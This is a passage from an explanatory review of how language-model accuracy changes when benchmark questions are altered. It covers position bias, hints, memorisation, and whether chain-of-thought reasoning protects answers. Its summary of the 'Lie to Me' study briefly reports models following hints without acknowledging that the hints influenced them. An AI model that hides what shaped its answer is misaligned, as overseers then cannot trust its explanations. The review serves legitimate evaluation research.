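An option's position is a cue that researchers can control exactly. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer in position A for every MMLU question, then in B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. Without a chain of thought or worked examples, the gap was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for a chain of thought reduced the gap to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but didn't change it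 for GPT-5.2.

They didn't split the questions by difficulty, but they did repeat the test in four other languages, in which many models are weaker. The questions have the same content, so this comes close to making one set of questions harder:

| Model, with a chain of thought | Gap in English | Average gap in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 9.8 |
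| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

All eight models had a larger average gap outside English. Some of the increase is noise, because each score in the other languages comes from 1,425 questions instead of about 14,000. Noise could add a point or two, enough to explain DeepSeek-V4's increase but not most of the others. The result supports the idea that models rely more on position when they are less confident, although translation may also affect how they process the option labels.

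Changing the order of the options doesn't reveal whether a model relies on cues in their content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the options of legal questions without the questions. If a model ignores the content and only favours certain positions, its four accuracies, one for each position of the right answer, must add up to 100%. Amazon's Nova Pro came close, at 108.5%, an average of 27.1%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Another model favoured almost no position but picked the right answer from the options alone most often. A reordering test would make that model look robust on both easy and hard questions, however much it relied on the options' content.

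A hint that suggests an answer is a stronger cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 300 MMLU questions and 198 harder ones from GPQA Diamond. Young added six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the metadata. The total number of runs suggests that each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with one. If so, hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 cases, or 29%. Young mainly measured how often models acknowledge that a hint influenced them, which doesn't show whether hints change answers more often on MMLU or GPQA.

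The effect of hints that give the right answer is harder to interpret. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), such hints raised Gemini's accuracy from 68% to 87% on GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with large numbers. The gains were smallest on MATH-500, a set of contest problems where models already scored well. Models may rely on hints more when they are unsure, but a ceiling effect would produce the same pattern, since models that already score well have little room to improve.

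### Memorised answers

The formula for cues also applies to memorised answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, and an alteration makes those answers useless. If the model can work out 90% of the memorised easy questions but only 30% of the memorised hard ones, it loses 4 points on the easy tier and 14 on the hard tier. Memorisation can therefore make hard questions lose more accuracy than easy ones, even if the model has memorised fewer of them.

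Whether a model has memorised fewer answers to hard questions than to easy ones depends on where the questions come from. Ishraq and colleagues found that harder olympiad problems were more familiar to models, but an obscure exam question may be just as hard and appear nowhere online. The growing "reasoning gap" in MATH() doesn't show whether models have memorised more of the hard answers, because that measure rises with difficulty even without memorisation.

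Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) tested for memorisation in two ways in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*. They first gave GPT-4o 1,191 LeetCode exercises and compared its performance on older ones with newer ones, which are less likely to be in its training data. GPT-4o did worse on newer medium and hard exercises but not on newer easy ones. This is what you would expect if memorisation matters only when the model can't easily work out the answer. But newer exercises might also be harder than older ones with the same difficulty label.

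They then took the 750 exercises that GPT-4o had solved and replaced one to three keywords with synonyms. The number solved in each tier before the change follows approximately from the published accuracies:

| Tier | Original accuracy | Solved originally | Still solved, one word replaced | Still solved, three words replaced | Lost after one replacement | Expected loss on an unaltered retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
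| Easy | 77% | about 238 | 227 | 225 | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 64% | about 366 | 341 | 334 | 7% | 8% |
| Hard | 48% | about 149 | 126 | 121 | 15% | 11% |

The share of solved exercises that GPT-4o lost was about three times as large on the hard tier as on the easy one. Jo and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence of memorisation. However, they kept only exercises that GPT-4o had solved once, which makes hard questions look more fragile than they are. The last column shows what an unaltered retest would produce if GPT-4o's answers varied as much as Llama 3 8B's did in Cacioli's test (ρ = 0.78). That much variation would explain nearly all of the losses, leaving about six hard exercises unexplained. GPT-4o may be more consistent than Llama 3, in which case the synonyms caused more of the losses.

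*BenchMarker* measures contamination and accuracy together on benchmarks of different difficulty. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for each question with its answer and had GPT-5 judge whether the results contained a close copy. They found copies of 45% of MMLU questions but only 24% of MMLU-Pro questions. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions with copies online and 75% on the rest. On SuperGPQA, the models averaged 47% on questions with copies online and 48% on the rest.

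These results fit the idea that memory helps models less on harder questions. If memory caused the whole 10-point difference on MMLU, it would add about 4.5 points to the overall score (45% of 10). Altering the questions to make those memories useless would therefore remove at most that much from the MMLU score, and nothing from the SuperGPQA score.

The cause is uncertain, though. Questions that appear on many study websites may cover better-known facts, which would make them easier even for a model that had never seen them. The search also missed many copies that people could find, so the questions it didn't find include contaminated ones. The pattern isn't consistent across benchmarks either, since models scored higher on the questions found online in only 4 of the 12 sets. Two of those four, ARC and HellaSwag (a test of everyday common sense), are among the less advanced sets, but so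 are several in which models scored lower on the questions found online.

### Testing for cues and memory directly

Researchers can measure cue use without inferring it from the accuracy drop. They should first report how well models that see only the cues score on each difficulty tier, using several models and adjusting for the chance level. They should also run these models on the altered questions. If their scores don't change, the alteration left their cues in place, so a stable score from a model that sees the full question doesn't show whether it used those cues.

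Another way to test whether models rely on a cue is to remove it. In one ARC question, the options for demonstrating an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model could no longer find the answer this way. Removing such cues from many easy and hard questions, and then asking the questions in full, would show whether models had needed the cues for the easy questions or the hard ones.

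A more drastic change is to remove all the choices and have the model write its own answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, Chandak and colleagues found that multiple-choice results agreed poorly with whether the model could produce the right answer. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer without the choices. Comparing the two formats on easy questions as well would show whether the choices help more on easy or hard ones.

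Misleading cues give the clearest evidence that cues influence a model's answers. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), every hint points to a wrong option, so a model can't follow the hint and be right. Difficulty tiers are best compared by how much more often the model chooses the hinted option with the hint than without it. Counting only right answers that turn wrong would bring back the floor effect, because the model has fewer right answers to lose on hard questions.

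The best way to test for reliance on memorised answers is to compare a model's accuracy on old and newly written hard questions. Experts could write the new questions after the model's training ends, match them to the old ones by how hard people find them, and keep them offline. The model would then answer both sets in their original and altered forms. If accuracy falls more on the old questions than on the new ones, memorisation is a likely cause. If it falls equally on both, the model probably wasn't relying on memorised answers to the old questions, or it could still use those answers after the alterations.

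## Whether hard questions draw on more reasoning, and whether that protects the answer

If a model can't answer hard questions from cues or memory, it has to work them out, and some researchers think this makes its answers more robust. Roh and colleagues suggested something similar when they linked the gains on hard story exercises to deeper reasoning. The explanation combines three claims:

1. Models reason more on hard questions than on easy ones.
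2. Their answers to hard questions depend more on that reasoning.
3. An answer that depends on reasoning changes less when the question is altered.

The evidence is fairly good for the claim about length, weaker for the claim about dependence, and mixed for the claim about protection.

### How much models reason on easy and hard questions

*HyperLogic* (2026), a set of 195 Chinese logic problems, comes with reasoning lengths for seven leading models. Each problem has several sub-questions, and a model must answer all of them correctly to get credit. The developers ranked the problems by the seven models' average error rate and split them into thirds. These are median lengths in thousands of tokens:

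| Model | Accuracy | Easiest third, right answers | Hardest third, right answers | Hardest third, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 11.4 | 31.9 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2% | 7.4 | 73.4 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9% | 13.5 | 43.0 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 11.3 | 33.2 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 28.3 | 61.6 | 41.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.6% | 32.3 | 63.7 | 67.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6% | 6.5 | 11.9 | 26.4 |

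Every model wrote more when it correctly answered problems in the hardest third than in the easiest third, from about 1.8 times as much for Doubao to ten times as much for Claude. Part of this difference could come from the format, since a problem with more sub-questions takes longer to answer and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

A hard problem doesn't always lead to long reasoning. On the hardest third of problems, Claude's wrong answers were only about an eighth as long as its right ones. Models that wrote more also weren't more accurate overall. GLM-5.3 had the longest median length, at 52,700 tokens, but it reached its output limit without a readable answer in 99 of 585 runs.

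Some of the extra length is repetition. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 wrote an estimated 6,400 and 6,800 tokens on average after drafting a complete answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a similar habit in earlier reasoning models, which often found the solution to a simple puzzle early and then kept exploring wrong ones. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models tend to reason too long on simple problems and too little on complex ones.

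Many easy questions need hardly any reasoning. *When2Think* (2026) trained a model to choose between reasoning first and answering directly. On MATH-500, the model reasoned first on about 20% of the easiest problems (level 1) and over 70% of the hardest (level 5). It still solved 95.8% of the level-1 problems, with about half as many tokens as a comparison model that always reasoned. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems but used it more often on the harder AIME. Both models were specially trained to choose when to reason, so their results show that direct answers can be enough on easy questions, but not how often ordinary models give them.

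The length of the reasoning seems to matter most on questions of medium difficulty. A study by He and colleagues compared longer and shorter answers by the same Qwen3 models to the same mathematics questions. On questions that a model solved in 25% to 75% of its runs, its answers were most accurate when they were about as long as its average correct answer, and less accurate when they were much longer or shorter. Length made little difference on questions that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed. This is only a correlation, and a model may also write more because it is already failing to solve the question.

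### Corrupting one step of the reasoning

A model can write long reasoning without using it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu tested for this with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step of the solution, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there.

In the baker example from the start, the model might write that 4 trays of 6 rolls make 24. Suppose the experimenter changes the 24 to 27. The model can ignore the error and still answer 15, point out the error and correct it, or carry the error through, subtracting 9 from 27 and answering 18.

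Jia and Mu used seven kinds of edit. Two changed a number or an arithmetic operation. The other five changed the argument in words, for example by confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. They tested three small models on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows how often the error carried through to a wrong answer, with the model's original accuracy in brackets:

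| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

On GSM8K, Gemma usually reached the right answer as if the corrupted step weren't there. Jia and Mu call such reasoning "decorative". On BBH, Gemma followed the error about ten times as often, so its answers there depended more on the written steps.

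The figure for BBH is probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong when they were words or letters. In a random sample, human annotators found that errors carried through in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% under the study's labels. Their rates were 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K, so the rate still rises with difficulty, but less steeply.

The original comparison also mixed difficulty with the type of edit, since GSM8K was the only set with altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore tried both types on GSM8K and on a BBH task that consists entirely of multistep arithmetic:

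| Type of edit, Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors carried through more often on the harder task with either type of edit. But on multistep arithmetic, the results for the two types of edit differed by 46 points. On two other BBH tasks, changed numbers did slightly less harm than misleading statements, perhaps because the numbers had little to do with the task. So the type of edit can matter a lot on a particular task, even though difficulty mattered far more in Jia and Mu's regression across all tasks.

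Jia and Mu consider the comparison within MMLU their best evidence, because all 29 subjects had the same question format and the same kinds of edit. The rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. But the global facts questions test knowledge more than reasoning. A model that can't recall a fact may follow a confident statement about it, much as uncertain models may rely more on cues. In that case, a high rate shows that the model relies on what is already written, not that it needs several steps to work out the answer.

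The DeepSeek model, which was specially trained in reasoning, let far fewer errors through. The training may have taught it to check its work. However, the edited steps came from the explanation it writes after its main reasoning, when it may already have settled on an answer. Jia and Mu call its results an exception to the trend because it let errors through less often on MMLU than on GSM8K. But it was also more accurate on MMLU, so it does let more errors through as the questions become harder for it.

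But a model's accuracy doesn't fully predict how often errors carry through, because something about the tasks also matters. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BBH were about equally accurate, at 55.3% and 57.9%, but errors carried through 12.4% of the time for Llama and 40.9% for Gemma.

Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. This could exaggerate the trend, because such a filter tends to make hard questions look more fragile than they are. Making harmless edits to a step, such as rewording it, would show how large this effect is. All three models also have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so much larger models may behave differently.

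Comparing answers with and without reasoning also suggests that reasoning matters less on easy tasks. On tasks about the letters in words, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking mode, which makes a model reason before answering, made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B's results when accuracy was already near the maximum. For Qwen3.6-27B, thinking lowered accuracy at recognising palindromes. *MMLU-Pro* showed that a chain of thought helped GPT-4o much more on its benchmark than on the easier MMLU.

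### How dependence on reasoning could help or hurt

Written steps could protect an answer from changes in wording. Once the model has correctly written that there are 24 rolls, later steps can use that number, and it no longer matters whether the question said "4 trays with 6 rolls each" or "4 trays of 6 rolls". But if the model misreads the altered question and writes the wrong number, later steps that use it carry the mistake into the answer.

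In a simple model, a solution has *n* steps, each step has a chance *s* of a slip, and a share *t* of the slips carry through. If slips are independent, the chance of a right answer is

(1 − *s* × *t*)^*n*

Suppose an alteration doubles the chance of a slip from 2% to 4%. The shares that carry through are close to Gemma's on GSM8K and BBH, and the other numbers are invented:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
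| Number of steps | 4 | 10 |
| Slips that carry through | 4% | 41% |
| Accuracy before the alteration | 99.7% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy after the alteration | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy drop | 0.3 points | 7.3 points |

Here, the hard questions lose much more accuracy because they depend more on reasoning. Misreading a question also tends to cause an error early in the solution, where errors do the most harm. In Jia and Mu's experiment, errors carried through in 33.5% of cases when the corrupted step was about a quarter of the way into the solution, and in 22.5% when it was three quarters of the way in.

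A theoretical result partly supports the idea that reasoning protects answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, calculated how much the input can change before the output changes by more than a set amount. This limit rises with the number of reasoning steps, but even infinitely many steps can't completely remove the effect of the change.

Whether difficulty protects an answer can also depend on the kind of alteration. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four models that answer without written reasoning 1,440 small calculations on simulated web pages, at eight levels of difficulty. They added either a false result or a false statement about what the numbers meant. As the calculations became harder, the models accepted the false result more often but were misled by the false statement less often. Li and colleagues explain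 that models can calculate accurately on easy tasks, so a false statement about the numbers reliably leads them to the wrong answer, while on hard tasks they are more likely to fall back on a supplied result.

Jia and Mu edited the reasoning and left the question unchanged, so their experiment can't show whether reasoning protects a model's accuracy when the question is altered. Testing this requires comparing the same model with and without reasoning on the same altered questions.

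### Altered questions with and without reasoning

Several studies have made this comparison. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, added typing errors to about a tenth of the words in questions from four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues, who put nonsense words in front of questions, also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons. These are the accuracy drops in percentage points:

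| Alteration | Model and questions | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters from neighbouring keys | GPT-5.4, four benchmarks | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| Swapped letters or digits | GPT-5.4, four benchmarks | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Swapped letters or digits | GPT-4o, GSM8K | 2 | 20 |
| Nonsense words before the question | GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 2.1 | 0.6 at low effort, 0.3 at high |

Typing errors reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more when it reasoned than when it didn't, although its accuracy on the original questions was the same either way. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an early misreading affects more steps when the reasoning is longer.

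That may be right, but the test used only 100 questions from each benchmark. The gap of about 5.5 points between the two modes for neighbouring-key typos would have a standard error of 2.3 points if the typos turned no wrong answers into right ones and changed answers independently in each mode. If the typos corrected 5% of the answers in each mode, the standard error would be 3.2 points and the gap could be due to chance. Most of the gap comes from one benchmark, HellaSwag, where GPT-5.4 lost 6 points without reasoning and 23 with it.

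Some of the typing errors also changed the question. If "48 rolls" becomes "84 rolls", a model that reasons correctly gets a different answer and the scorer marks it wrong. In a separate analysis of GSM8K problems that four open-weight models had solved, 77% of the answers became wrong when the error was in a number and 33% when it wasn't.

GPT-4o's result shows why the accuracy drop alone can be misleading. A chain of thought raised its accuracy from 42% to 90% on the original problems and from 40% to 70% on the altered ones. Reasoning helped on both sets, but the higher accuracy on the original problems also left room for a larger drop, which grew from 2 percentage points to 20.

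With the nonsense words, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's success rates on individual questions changed much less when it reasoned at low effort, using about 130 reasoning tokens per question, than when it didn't reason. Higher effort helped only slightly more. Accuracy on the original questions also rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. The p(1 − p) rule predicts losses about 30% smaller at the higher accuracy, so the higher starting accuracy accounts for some of the improvement.

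Prompting the older GPT-4.1 for a chain of thought cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions from 19.7 to 6.4. The effect was smaller on SimpleQA's factual questions, where that loss fell from 11.8 to 7.6. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at high effort, the nonsense words rarely caused calculation errors any more, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

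Reasoning also helped models reject false or distracting information:

- In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna chose the suggested wrong answer in 35% of cases without reasoning and in 17% at low effort, with about 30 reasoning tokens per answer. This part used 48 tasks, each with both kinds of false claim.
- *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's thinking mode made it more robust to distracting documents, but took about six times as many tokens.
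- In *Brittlebench*, a chain of thought helped on most benchmarks.

A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that reasoning helps a model ignore or reject added information but can't restore information that typing errors have destroyed. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) doesn't fit this pattern. It added an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate economics exam, and models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others. The share of answers with correct written reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%.

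Turning off reasoning doesn't always stop a model from reasoning in its answer, which can make the difference between having reasoning on and off look too small. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines how models keep writing out their thinking when told not to. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 142 tokens per answer on MMLU-Pro, enough for a short calculation.

### When an alteration changes the length of the reasoning

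An alteration could raise accuracy by making the model reason more, and this is most likely if the model would otherwise have answered too quickly. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 6.7 points from no reasoning to low effort, but by only 1.6 from low to high effort. Rewording that makes a question look harder might similarly raise accuracy by prompting a model to reason, if the model decides for itself whether to do so.

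Some alterations lengthened a model's output without raising its accuracy. With the nonsense words, GPT-5.4's reasoning at high effort grew from 486 to 536 tokens on average, and its accuracy fell by 0.3 points. In *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), long passages of Shakespeare before MATH-500 problems lengthened the answers of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model without special reasoning training, from 925 to 1,162 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.8%.

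In most of their tests, Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text made models reason less:

| Model and questions | Added context | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad problems | Shakespeare | 28,771 → 16,415 | 74.5% → 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, olympiad problems | Shakespeare | 24,180 → 11,876 | 73.8% → 64.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | Shakespeare | 10,762 → 3,711 | 78.3% → 57.6% |
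| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | An earlier, unrelated problem | 12,927 → 3,334 | 89.6% → 88.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, olympiad problems | An earlier, unrelated problem | 29,615 → 30,421 | 74.8% → 72.8% |

Shorter reasoning doesn't explain all of the accuracy losses. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning was 74% shorter, but its accuracy fell by less than a point, while Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning was slightly longer and its accuracy fell by 2 points.

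The models mainly did less checking. In Qwen3-32B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the part before the first proposed answer was 12% shorter with the Shakespeare text, while the part after it was 36% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues also took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. Because the reasoning up to that point was the same, the added text must have caused the difference.

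They also ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each with and without the added text. For both Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, the losses fell mainly on medium and hard problems. They sorted the problems by the models' accuracy without the added text, which would tend to make hard problems look as if they improved, so this bias can't explain the result. The ceiling probably protected the easy problems, and 30 problems are too few to say much about hard problems in general. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if more reasoning protected the answers to hard questions.

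Zhang and colleagues found one gain that could be real and could come from longer reasoning. The nonsense words raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at its lowest reasoning effort, by 8.5 points on GPQA. The test used repeated runs of 190 questions, so luck on individual runs probably doesn't explain the gain. The cause is unknown, but comparing the length of the model's reasoning with and without the nonsense words would show whether it reasoned more. The same comparison would help explain the gains on hard story exercises.

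Even when an alteration prompts longer reasoning, accuracy does not always improve. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which gpt-oss-20b first wrote "maybe in 2005" and then expressed fair confidence in the date as it reasoned longer, although the answer was wrong. In tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors were concentrated in the longest responses, most clearly on the most complex benchmark. This may be partly because models write more on questions they would fail anyway.

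### Testing whether reasoning protects hard questions

None of these experiments compares a model with and without reasoning on altered questions of different difficulty. Such a test needs the original and altered versions of every question, with reasoning on and off, in each difficulty tier. The protection that reasoning gives in a tier is then

protection = drop without reasoning − drop with reasoning

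If hard questions lose less accuracy because they draw on more reasoning, then reasoning should reduce the loss from alteration on hard questions, and reduce it less on easy ones. Reasoning also raises accuracy, which changes how close each difficulty tier is to the floor or ceiling and can therefore change the loss in percentage points, so the difference between tiers should also appear in log-odds.

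Researchers should record the length of the reasoning for both versions of each question. If an alteration raises accuracy and lengthens the reasoning, they can repeat the test with the same number of reasoning tokens for both versions. If the gain disappears, the longer reasoning probably caused it. If the gain remains, the altered question may be clearer or easier.
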